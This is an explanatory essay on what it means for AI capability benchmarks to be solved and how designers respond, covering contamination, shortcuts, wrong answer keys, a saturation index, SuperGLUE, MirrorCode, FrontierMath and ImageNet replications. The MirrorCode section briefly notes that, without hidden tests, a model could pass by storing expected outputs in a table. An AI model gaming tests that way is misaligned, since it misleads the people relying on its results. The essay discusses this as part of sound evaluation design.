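# How evaluation designers should respond when a capability benchmark is solved

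## What it means for a benchmark to be solved

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks resemble school exams. A model answers the questions, a program marks the answers, and developers can publish the resulting percentage next to those of rival models. After some months or years, the best models get nearly everything right, and the field calls the benchmark solved. Its designers then have to decide whether to write a harder version, repair the old one, hide the questions, look for questions that current models fail, or retire the test. The right choice depends on why the scores are so high, which designers can't tell from the percentage alone.

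### How a benchmark produces a score

MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark, has 1,273 test questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient, asks for a diagnosis or a treatment decision, and offers four choices. A model's score is the share of questions on which its choice matches the answer key. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports scores from 67.5% to 94.7% for fourteen models run on MedQA in September 2026.

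Interpreting such numbers requires a reference point, usually a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The result depends on which group is chosen. All fourteen models beat the 60% that a human candidate needs to pass the exam, but only two of the six smaller models in the study's main comparison beat the higher score of human experts. A claim that AI has reached "human level" on MedQA is therefore incomplete without specifying the group of people used for comparison.

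Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade. When a model writes its own answer, a program or a second model must grade it, and the grade can be wrong. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* gives the example of a grader that rejects "4.00" because the correct answer is listed as "4".

Models are also tested inside a harness, the software that sets their memory, tools and number of attempts, so a score reflects both the model and the harness. The rule for counting attempts can even determine whether a benchmark looks solved. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) presents 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into families of four. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt, which leaves almost nothing to measure. When the scoring rule required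 consistent success over repeated attempts and related prompts, the same five averaged 85.8%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

### Why a score might be near the top

The most welcome explanation for a solved benchmark is that models have mastered the ability it was meant to test. The score supports this conclusion only if the test has construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the ability its designers claim it does. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of construct validity in language-model benchmarks, advises designers to measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". If a test meets that standard, many models scoring near the top is good news because it shows that they can reliably do the task, as Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*.

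But the test questions, or close copies of them, may have been in the model's training data. This is called contamination, and it allows a model to recall an answer instead of working it out. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 1,000 questions from each of twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and searched the web for copies. They found copies of 45% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and 47% of those from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On MMLU, ten models averaged 85% on the questions that were online and 75% on the others. On TruthfulQA, they averaged 76% on the questions that were online and 78% on the others, so finding copies online does not prove that a score is inflated.

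Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for memorization more directly by showing models only the answer choices of a medical question and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models managed this for one question in four, which is hard to do without having seen the exam. But the models remained accurate on questions they could not reconstruct. This suggests that memorization explains rather little of the high medical scores, although a failed reconstruction does not prove that a question was new to the model.

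A model may also get the right answer by a shortcut, using a cue unrelated to the ability under test. Balepur and colleagues discuss a question about what belongs in a recycling bin, with the choices used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model that sees only the choices can pick the can because it is the only drink on the list. It can also infer from the choices that the question must be about recycling, which takes real knowledge. On TruthfulQA, strong models could answer 83% of questions from the choices alone, but only 6% remained as shortcuts after the researchers set aside the cases in which the models had correctly inferred the question.

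Answer choices also help models in less suspicious ways. In the medical study, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when models had to answer without seeing the choices. Not all of the drop should be read as lost competence, because an exam question may have several defensible answers until the choices narrow them down. Still, a score above 90% on MedQA shows that a model can recognise the right diagnosis among four choices, whereas a doctor usually has to make a diagnosis without such a list.

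Finally, the remaining errors may be in the test itself. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes the simplest case, a question whose source gives the answer as B while the MMLU key has C. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared the answers of twelve models on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer and the key had a different one. Yue and Vance could determine the correct answer to 63 of these, and the key was wrong each time. Unanimous disagreement with the key is a good sign of an error, but it missed 51 of 85 faulty keys that human experts had already corrected.

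Faults like these lower the ceiling, the highest score that a benchmark allows in practice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming benchmark, are broken. If correct programs fail all of those tasks, a model that writes perfect code will score about 70%, so the benchmark is solved at a score that looks mediocre. A score far above that ceiling would be a warning sign, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer key repeatedly unless it has already seen the key.

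### Saturation, stagnation and human level

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are approaching its ceiling and are too close to distinguish reliably with statistics.

Akhtar and Reuel (2026) call it stagnation when scores have merely bunched together well below the ceiling. The top models may all lack the same ability, or the test may be too noisy to distinguish them. A new kind of model can then spread the scores out again. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, the conference slides for the study, cites the first version of the ARC reasoning puzzles as an example.

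The definition excludes reaching human level, which is a separate event. Good human baselines are hard to obtain, and researchers measure them inconsistently. Models that all pass a human baseline can also differ widely in score. On MedQA, all fourteen models score above the human pass mark, but the best scores 27 points higher than the worst.

### The saturation index

To turn the definition into a number, Akhtar and colleagues take the scores of the five best models on a benchmark and ask how large the gap between first and fifth is compared with the noise in the scores. A test is only a sample of the questions that its designers could have asked, so some of any gap is luck. For a score s, written as a fraction, the authors estimate the noise with the usual formula for a standard error:

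SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff )

Ordinarily n_eff would be the number of questions, n. The authors use its square root instead (n_eff = n^0.5), so a test of 400 questions counts as if it had 20. They do this because the benchmarks in their sample range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and if n_eff were n, the largest tests would have standard errors so small that they would almost never count as saturated.

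The next step combines the noise in the first score, s₁, and in the fifth, s₅, into a standard error for the gap, and divides the gap by it:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

The saturation index is then exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. The paper labels values from 0.7 as high saturation, values from 0.9 as very high, and values from 0.01 up to 0.3 as low.

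Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 93%. With 20 effective questions, the standard error of the gap is about 7.5 percentage points. The actual gap of 2 points is only 0.27 of that, and the index comes to 0.93, or very high saturation. The exponent is a choice, however, and the authors also tried 0 and 1:

| Exponent | Effective questions | Standard error of the gap | R | Index |
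|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33.6 points | 0.06 | above 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 7.5 points | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 400 | 1.7 points | 1.19 | 0.24 |

Using the full size of the test moves the same five models from "very high" saturation to "low", so the verdict depends heavily on how one models the noise. In the study's own checks, changing the exponent from 0.5 to 1 left the ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks kept their label. The index is a reasonable tool for comparing benchmarks with one another, but a much weaker yes-or-no test of whether a particular benchmark is finished.

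Even the value of 0.24 is less reassuring than its label suggests. The authors also state the conventional standard, by which two models are statistically indistinguishable if the gap between their scores is within 1.96 standard errors. In the example, the gap is 1.19 standard errors with the full test size, so the benchmark still doesn't separate the first-ranked model from the fifth. However, the formula treats the two scores as independent, although both models answer the same questions. If they tend to get the same questions wrong, comparing them question by question can detect differences that the formula misses.

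The index also leaves out half of the definition, because it uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling. The leading model therefore always counts as being at the ceiling. MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, has an index of 0.92 and top scores of 98% to 99%, which fits the ordinary meaning of solved. LiveBench, a test that its designers update regularly to limit contamination, has a higher index of 0.99, but its top models score only about 79%. The paper describes LiveBench as a case of stagnation.

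### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They took most of these from the reports that large developers published with their models between January 2022 and November 2025. A team of 23 researchers recorded properties of each benchmark, such as its age, its size and how its designers collected the questions. Twenty-nine of the 60 showed high or very high saturation. Given the LiveBench case, that count includes some stagnant benchmarks. It also depends on which models were on public leaderboards at the time of the snapshot, and these leaderboards are often out of date.

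Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The share with a high index was 42.9% among those released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend is not statistically significant on its own. In a joint model of many properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors, with older and smaller tests more saturated. The authors suspect that developers gradually tune their models to any test that stays the same for long, but they acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. The effect of size is partly arithmetic, because the index is calculated using the number of questions and gives a larger test a lower value than a smaller one with the same scores.

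Several popular remedies made little difference. Tests that require free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests, and the study found no meaningful difference between its 56 public benchmarks and the four with a held-out set, which contains questions that designers keep from the public and usually from model developers. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts, however, were less saturated than others of comparable age, and the authors think that adversarial collection, which means selecting questions that current models get wrong, may also help.

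### What people use the scores for

How much saturation matters depends on what a reader wants from the score. The most common use is ranking models, and saturation makes the order of the top few depend on luck and on flaws in the questions. When Balepur and colleagues removed questions with two or more writing errors from their twelve benchmarks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first among ten models. Removing the same number of questions at random raised it only to second. A benchmark that can no longer rank the top models may still rank the others. For example, MedQA is still useful to a hospital that needs a small model on its own computers, because the smaller models' scores still differ widely.

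Forecasters want comparable scores over several years so they can estimate how fast AI is improving. Once scores reach the benchmark's ceiling, they stop rising even if the underlying ability keeps improving. A plateau below the ceiling can also mislead forecasters, since scores stuck at 79% may look like a limit of the technology until a new kind of model scores higher.

The last use is deciding whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI links accurate measurement to decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. Such decisions rest on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could seriously help someone cause large-scale harm or cause it by itself. Developers use the results to judge whether the model has crossed a safety threshold, a level of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards or other action. How the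 model compares with others hardly matters for this purpose. Developers often use a rule-out test, which a dangerous model would almost surely pass, so that failure is evidence of safety. That evidence is only as good as the elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's best performance. Broken tasks weaken it further, because a capable model can fail them for reasons unrelated to its ability.

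## Building a harder version: from GLUE to SuperGLUE and after

The obvious response to a solved benchmark is to build a harder one. Defenders of this approach argue that researchers work on the failures a test exposes, so a test that models no longer fail gives them nothing to aim at. They call the gap between the best model's score and the highest possible score "headroom". Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) already made a version of this argument in *GLUE*, criticising an earlier collection of language tests for including tasks so close to solved that their scores carried little information. Their own benchmark lasted about fifteen months before a model passed its human baseline.

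### GLUE and the people it was measured against

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) combines nine tasks on English sentences. In one task, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another, whether a film review is positive. In three more, it judges how close two sentences are in meaning. The other four test inference, for example whether a statement follows from a news report. A developer trains a model on the examples supplied with each task and submits the model's answers to the test questions. The GLUE score is the average over the nine tasks. The best model the designers tried in 2018 scored 70.0, and they concluded that solving GLUE was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods".

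Google's language model BERT soon scored about 80 on GLUE, and researchers urgently needed to know how much room for improvement was left. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, hired crowd workers, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, and collected five answers to each of up to 500 test questions per task. The majority answers scored 87.1. On 24 May 2019 the best model scored 83.9. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report in *SuperGLUE* that another model had reached 88.4 by early July.

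The human baseline that models passed so quickly was low, and Nangia and Bowman called it conservative. On the task of judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, BERT beat the workers by 9 points of accuracy, but it had trained on 364,000 examples, while the workers had seen 20. On the test questions where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5, a wider gap than on the full test. This suggests that vague instructions had lowered the workers' scores on the other questions.

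GLUE also came with a diagnostic set of sentence pairs that experts built to test points such as negation and logic. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing, people scored 0.80 and the best models 0.42. On some kinds of sentence, models did no better than chance. The designers therefore had good evidence that models had passed the nine tasks without acquiring the general ability GLUE was meant to track. They wrote that much remained to be done, but that the original benchmark was "no longer a suitable metric for quantifying such progress". The case for replacement is most convincing here because the designers could point to specific errors that the headline score no longer reflected.

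### How the designers chose SuperGLUE's tasks

The team issued a public call for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They discarded those with restrictive licences and those whose formats would have pushed developers to build special-purpose models. For each remaining task they trained a BERT-based model and tested crowd workers, then dropped tasks that people found too hard without long training or that BERT found too easy. Wang and colleagues published figures for some of the rejected tasks, which makes the filter visible:

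| Task | BERT-based model | People | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-Wiki (do two sentences mean the same?) | 91.9 | 84 | rejected |
| Query Well-Formedness (is a search query well formed?) | 82.3 | 88.4 | rejected |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 79.0 | 89.0 | kept |
| COPA (which event is the cause or effect?) | 73.8 | 100 | kept |
| WSC (whom or what does a pronoun refer to?) | 64.3 | 100 | kept |

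SuperGLUE's final set had eight tasks, two of them from GLUE. The designers' best model averaged 71.5 and people averaged 89.8, a gap of 18.3 points that Wang and colleagues expected to be hard to close.

The gap between models and humans on SuperGLUE closed within twenty months of the benchmark's first appearance in May 2019. The conference slides for *DeBERTa* (2020), which describes a Microsoft language model, list scores of 84.6 for Facebook's RoBERTa, 89.3 for Google's T5, and 89.9 for a single DeBERTa model. Models officially passed the human score in the first week of 2021. Endicott reports in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* that a Google system reached 90.2 on 5 January and Microsoft's reached 90.3 a day later.

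Half a point above the human average is weak evidence that a model has overtaken people. For tasks without an existing human score, the designers had five workers answer each of 100 test questions (the whole test set for WSC) and used the majority answer as the baseline. A score of 89% on 100 questions, as on BoolQ, has a standard error of about 3.1 points. Since each task counts for an eighth of the total, BoolQ alone adds about 0.4 points of noise to the human average, nearly as much as DeBERTa's winning margin. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concludes that these baselines are unreliable. A majority vote of five also doesn't show how well one person would do, because it can correct individual workers' mistakes.

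When Microsoft's researchers announced the result, they wrote that the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding. Sam Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's designers, told VentureBeat (*AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*) that the benchmark could detect little further progress and that no successor was coming soon.

The case for replacement requires that SuperGLUE redirected research, which is harder to establish. Developers of GPT and BERT had used GLUE to test and advertise their models, so benchmarks clearly had their attention. Bowman credited the gains on SuperGLUE to better ways of learning from unlabelled text and adapting the result to particular tasks. Researchers were already pursuing those methods when SuperGLUE appeared, so they might have made the same progress without it.

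### What choosing tasks by the gap does to the score

BERT scored about 80 on GLUE and 69 on SuperGLUE, while the human score rose from 87.1 to 89.8. A test that is harder for models but slightly easier for people measures a different mix of abilities, rather than harder levels of the same ones. SuperGLUE's mix depends on what BERT happened to be bad at in 2019.

SuperGLUE differed from GLUE partly in having smaller training sets. Two of GLUE's tasks had more than 350,000 training examples each, whereas nearly half of SuperGLUE's had fewer than 1,000. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT to 500 examples per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5, almost exactly what it later scored on SuperGLUE. The match may be a coincidence, but the experiment shows that scarce training data could by itself produce a drop of that size. Learning from a few examples is worth measuring, as Nangia and Bowman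 had recommended, but it is a narrower subject than "language understanding". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticises treating a particular set of tasks as a general marker of the field's progress.

The opening score was also low because of how the tasks were chosen. A gap between a model's score and people's reflects both lasting difficulty and the peculiarities of that model and its training, so choosing the tasks with the widest gaps selects for both. The widest gap was on WSC, a pronoun task with only 554 training examples, where the BERT-based model scored 64.3%, slightly worse than always giving the more common answer. Wang and colleagues note that other researchers had just reached 90.4% on GLUE's version of the task by generating extra training examples. Much of the 35-point gap was therefore due to a weakness of the baseline.

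If designers keep the tasks on which one model did worst, the next model will tend to do better on them even without a general advance, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. RoBERTa closed 13 of the 18 points between the opening score and the human baseline, but an unknown share of that gain came from the artificially low starting score. The designers had no easy way to avoid this, since a random draw from the 30 proposals would have included tasks that BERT had already mastered. They did publish the rejected tasks. When designers filter by model failure and keep the rejects secret, readers can't judge how much of a low score comes from the filter.

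### The line from MMLU to GPQA

SuperGLUE had no direct successor, but other teams kept building harder tests for newer models. These models no longer needed separate training for each task, so the tests could consist of questions alone. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, raised the number of answer choices from four to ten and replaced many of the easier questions.

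| Benchmark | Released | A leading score at release | A leading score near saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% (GPT-3) | 86% (GPT-4, March 2023) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | October 2022 | 74% (Codex) | 93% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024) |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% (GPT-4) | 92% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 73% (GPT-4o) | about 90% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |

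BIG-Bench Hard shows the SuperGLUE lesson more clearly. Suzgun and colleagues took 23 tasks from a larger collection because no earlier model had beaten the average human rater on them. Those models had answered directly, but when the team prompted OpenAI's Codex to write out its reasoning first, it beat the average rater on 17 of the 23. The paper that introduced the hard tasks therefore also showed that an existing model could handle most of them with better prompting.

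GPQA's designers made their benchmark difficult in a different way. They paid experts to write science questions and had other experts attempt them, both inside and outside the relevant field. A chemistry question, for instance, had to be too hard for physicists with access to the web. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, considers GPQA a success because it lasted about two years. In that time, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and several mathematics tests became too easy. Burnham attributes GPQA's longer useful life to the effort and money that went into it. Choosing questions by how people did on them, rather than by what the current model got wrong, may also have helped, but we can't tell from one benchmark which of these mattered.

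### MirrorCode: one kind of task at many sizes

Each of these replacements changed the questions as well as the difficulty. Some designers now try to keep the same kind of task and make it larger. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The model gets the program's documentation, some sample tests and a copy of the program that it can run on any input but not read. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including hidden ones, which make up about a third of the total. Without hidden tests, a model could store the expected answers in a table and pass without writing a working program.

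Tom Adamczewski, the format's lead developer, said on Epoch AI's podcast that the same set-up could extend from ten-line utilities to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. This range is attractive because designers could respond to each improvement in models by choosing a bigger program, without needing a new idea.

Models nevertheless caught up with much of MirrorCode while Adamczewski was still building it. Before its release, he said that many of the project's early tasks were already saturated. The best models failed only on the hardest tasks, at around 100,000 lines, and he guessed that a larger computing budget would be enough to solve those too. *The Epoch Brief* dates the benchmark's launch to June 2026. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56% and that no model could complete the most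 complex programs.

One of its results was a near-perfect copy of gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines. The copy took the model 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an unaided engineer would need between 2 and 17 weeks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, counts the task as solved, but the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, and the benchmark counts a task as unsolved if any test fails. The number of tests passed is more informative about what AI can do with software than the official mark.

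Epoch AI describes MirrorCode as "not fully solved". Its leaderboard now leaves out the small programs and scores 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages. It also allows each attempt 10 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), whereas the original study allowed 1 billion on all but the large programs. The new scores are not comparable with those in the study, so raising the difficulty within one format did not preserve the percentage score as a consistent measure. It did leave a more durable measure, the size of the largest program a model can rebuild within a given token limit.

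Size is an imperfect measure of difficulty because the programs are open source and models have probably seen the code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they had memorized. Memorization does not seem to explain most of the results, but it may have made some large programs easier than their length suggests. MirrorCode also covers only software that someone can specify exactly, which leaves out the large part of programming that consists of working out what to build.

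### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's other response to saturation is to ask questions that nobody has answered. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* began with a pilot of 14 research problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Each comes with a verifier, a program that can check a proposed answer. One problem asks for a polynomial with a particular symmetry. Nobody has found one, but a computer can quickly check a candidate.

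This benchmark defines difficulty by mathematical importance, in four tiers. The lowest tier is for "moderately interesting" problems that are at least ten years old and that at least two independent teams have worked on. The highest is for breakthroughs that the typical mathematician would want to hear about, even from outside their own field. Unlike SuperGLUE's designers, the team did not choose problems because models failed on them, so a low score does not result from that kind of selection. However, the need for a verifier favours concrete constructions, especially in combinatorics and number theory, over building new theories.

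In the pilot's first trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think made little progress and sometimes stopped trying once they had identified a problem as open. According to AI Beat's *When an AI writes the math paper* (2026), the first solution came in March 2026, when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.4 Pro to settle a question about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* notes that the mathematician who contributed the question had rated it moderately interesting. He and a co-author had failed to solve it in 2019 and several times since. The full benchmark followed in July 2026, and Epoch AI had announced a second solution by August, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

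Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath: Open Problems* gives no percentage scores, because problems leave the benchmark once they are solved. Otherwise, later models could look up the published answers. The test can show that AI has solved a problem of a given importance, but it cannot rank models. The share of problems that can be solved is also unknown. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10%, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that a verifier could accept. If models stop at 70%, nobody will be able to tell at first whether the remaining problems are too hard for them or have no acceptable solution.

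Epoch AI built a separate test to compare models, in which every model attempts the same open problems on the same budget. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 of the questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and allows $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none. This makes percentage scores possible again, but only while the answers stay unpublished.

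That may not be long. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and, in October 2026, released results on 372 of them, 63% of which were complete solutions. Such releases can use up a benchmark's questions without anyone running the benchmark. Human mathematicians can also do this. One solved a problem that Epoch AI had already accepted, and it had to be removed before the launch.

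### Is a harder test worth its price?

The main objection to building harder versions is that each new test costs more and stays useful for less time. The host of Epoch AI's podcast suggested to Burnham and Adamczewski that most benchmarks now last for months, and the best for a year or two, while a demanding one can cost millions of dollars. A single model can also solve or nearly solve several at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the top tier of the original FrontierMath, 99.9% on the third version of the ARC puzzles and 100% on a hacking test called ExploitBench. Running the tests is becoming expensive too. One attempt at a large MirrorCode program took 19 days and cost $2,600, and the leaderboard calls for ninety attempts per model.

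Adamczewski accepts that costs are rising but argues that the benefits are rising too, because the more capable AI becomes, the more it matters to know what it can do. If every existing benchmark were saturated, a test that still worked would be extremely valuable to the one team that had it. Burnham suggests judging the cost of benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue, which would make even a budget of millions look small.

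This is a good answer to the claim that harder tests are not worth building, but it does not explain who will pay for them. The public benefits from a trustworthy measurement whether or not it helps fund it. METR gave a grant for MirrorCode, and Schmidt Sciences gave one for the Open Problems pilot. Epoch AI also sells access to its verifiers, and at the July launch its only customer was OpenAI, whose models the benchmark tests. Epoch AI limits the conflict of interest by owning the benchmark and offering access to any buyer. Still, a designer who depends on the tested companies for revenue is in a weaker position than the value of the work would suggest.

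Time is also a constraint, and money can only partly relieve it. If a test takes six months to build, models may have mastered it by the time it is ready. Adamczewski thinks three engineers would have sped up MirrorCode's development a lot. He also guesses that AI assistance doubles the speed of his own work, though he admits that people estimate such gains badly. He finds that models lack taste in choosing programs for MirrorCode, but they can keep suggesting candidates for him to pick from. The bottleneck for Open Problems is thinking of problems, and Burnham has not found models good at that. He argues that a test saturated on the day it is released is still informative, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. That is true, but such a test provides only one measurement and cannot track later progress.

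More practically, he suggests releasing a few tasks early, from the hard end of the planned benchmark, and abandoning the project if models solve them. Even before that, a designer can give a sample task to the best available model and spend half a day trying to get it to succeed. The SuperGLUE team measured headroom with a model that others had already surpassed, and Suzgun's team found that a different prompt removed most of the headroom they had measured. A serious attempt to solve the tasks before paying for hundreds more would catch both mistakes.

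## Repairing and repeating the old test: ImageNet and FrontierMath

Rebuilding or correcting a solved test before moving to a harder one can show whether models gained the last few points by mastering the task or merely by adapting to the test's questions and answer key. It can also expose faults that would otherwise pass into the next version. Researchers did this over several years for ImageNet, a benchmark of recognising objects in photographs, and Epoch AI did it in 2026 for the original FrontierMath.

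### What ImageNet asks

The ImageNet test requires a model to assign a photograph to one of 1,000 categories, such as "pier" or "Saharan horned viper". Most researchers use the 50,000 photographs in the validation set. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the model's first choice matches the label, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which any of its first five choices does. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made ImageNet famous, has a top-1 accuracy of 56.5%. By 2018 the best model had reached 82.9% top-1 accuracy and 96% top-5 accuracy.

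Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, noted that the best models now surpassed human accuracy "by some measure", but a fair comparison was hard to make. The crowd workers who labelled the images had an easier task than the models, because they looked at search results for a word such as "pier" and marked the pictures that showed one. To take the test as a model does, a person must keep all 1,000 categories in mind, which *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) calls infeasible for untrained workers. Some categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", differ in little but name, so a person can recognise the object and still lose points. The headline claim that machines had overtaken people at seeing therefore went well beyond the evidence.

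### New photographs, same procedure

Recht's team repeated the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's designers had used, and kept to uploads from about the same period. Crowd workers got the original instructions, at least ten of them judged each image, and the team picked 10,000 images for the new test. The models lost roughly 11 to 14 points but finished in nearly the same order:

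| Model | Original test | New test | Rank (original → new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

To find the cause, the authors split the drop into three parts. Let S be the original test, S′ the new one, and D and D′ all the images that each procedure could have produced. In terms of accuracy:

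acc(S) − acc(S′) = [acc(S) − acc(D)] + [acc(D) − acc(D′)] + [acc(D′) − acc(S′)]

The first bracket is overfitting, or how closely developers have fitted their models to the particular images in S. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two procedures. The third is luck in drawing the new sample, which accounts for about one point either way with 10,000 images. Nobody can measure the first two brackets separately for a single model, but comparing many models helps.

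Developers had spent almost a decade choosing designs partly by their scores on the same images. If this had produced false gains, the newest models should have had the most of them and lost the most on fresh photographs. Older models would then have closed the gap, and the ranking would have changed. Recht and colleagues found the opposite pattern. A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

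A model that was 10 points ahead on the old test was therefore about 11 points ahead on the new one. The team repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark that developers had probably tuned against even more, and got a slope of 1.69. These results are strong evidence against the simple overfitting explanation. The team acknowledges that they do not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score on the new test by the same number of points.

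The remaining suspect is difficulty. From the same pool of photographs, the team built two more test sets that differed only in how many crowd workers had to agree that an image showed its category:

| How the team chose the images | Average share of workers who agreed | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
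| Highest agreement in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets were checked by hand for wrong labels, but the choice of images still moved scores by 14 points, about the gap between the best model and the weakest of AlexNet's neural-network successors. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) cites a later analysis that traces the original drop to a statistical bias in the replication. Such a bias can easily arise when about ten votes decide how clear an image is, because some unclear images get high ratings by luck and a team that matches images on those ratings will include them.

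The rebuilt test supports using ImageNet to choose between models, but it gives much less support for using the 83% figure to estimate how often a model will recognise an object, even in photographs from the same website.

### New conditions: ObjectNet

Photographs on Flickr tend to show objects the usual way up and in the usual places. A model can learn to rely on this, and testing it on a second batch of Flickr photographs won't reveal that it has. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) therefore paid people to take new pictures in their own homes. A phone app gave workers a randomly chosen room (from four), object rotation (from 50) and camera angle (from three), so the object's surroundings and position gave little clue to what it was. Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 pictures, and 50,000 passed the checks.

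The team tested six leading models from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Performance dropped by 40–45%, even though the objects were mostly centered and unobstructed. Further training on ObjectNet images helped only a little, which suggests that unfamiliarity with phone cameras was not the only problem. The random choice of conditions also makes the result easier to interpret than a low score on ImageNet-A, whose designers selected photographs that a model had misclassified.

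Models lost some accuracy because they struggled to pick the object out of the room, in addition to what they lost from odd angles. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports that accuracy rose by about 10–15% when models saw only the part of the picture containing the object. On bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. Even with this cropping, accuracy stayed far below ImageNet levels.

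ObjectNet scores rose along with ImageNet scores over the years, so the research had improved object recognition in general. But a designer who had only repeated the old procedure would have missed the larger weakness. ObjectNet's result is more useful than the repeated test's for deciding what to build next, because it identifies conditions that the old test left out.

### Same photographs, new labels

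Beyer's team kept the photographs but collected new labels for them. They had 19 models propose labels for each image, then kept only the proposals of six models that together missed few correct labels. The team kept the original label where all the models agreed with it. The remaining 24,889 images went to crowd workers, who saw up to eight candidate labels side by side and could accept more than one. Five workers judged each set of candidates. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the team dropped the other 3,163 images because they had no labels left. A model now scored a point if its first choice was any of the accepted labels.

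Each extra point on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Nearly half of the recent gains on the old labels therefore did not carry over to the new ones.

Leading models gained some of their ImageNet accuracy by learning which of several correct labels the labelling process tended to record, a skill of no use outside ImageNet. For example, more than three quarters of the pictures of desktop computers also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. A model that recognised everything in these pictures and picked one correct label at random would match the official label about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71% of the time.

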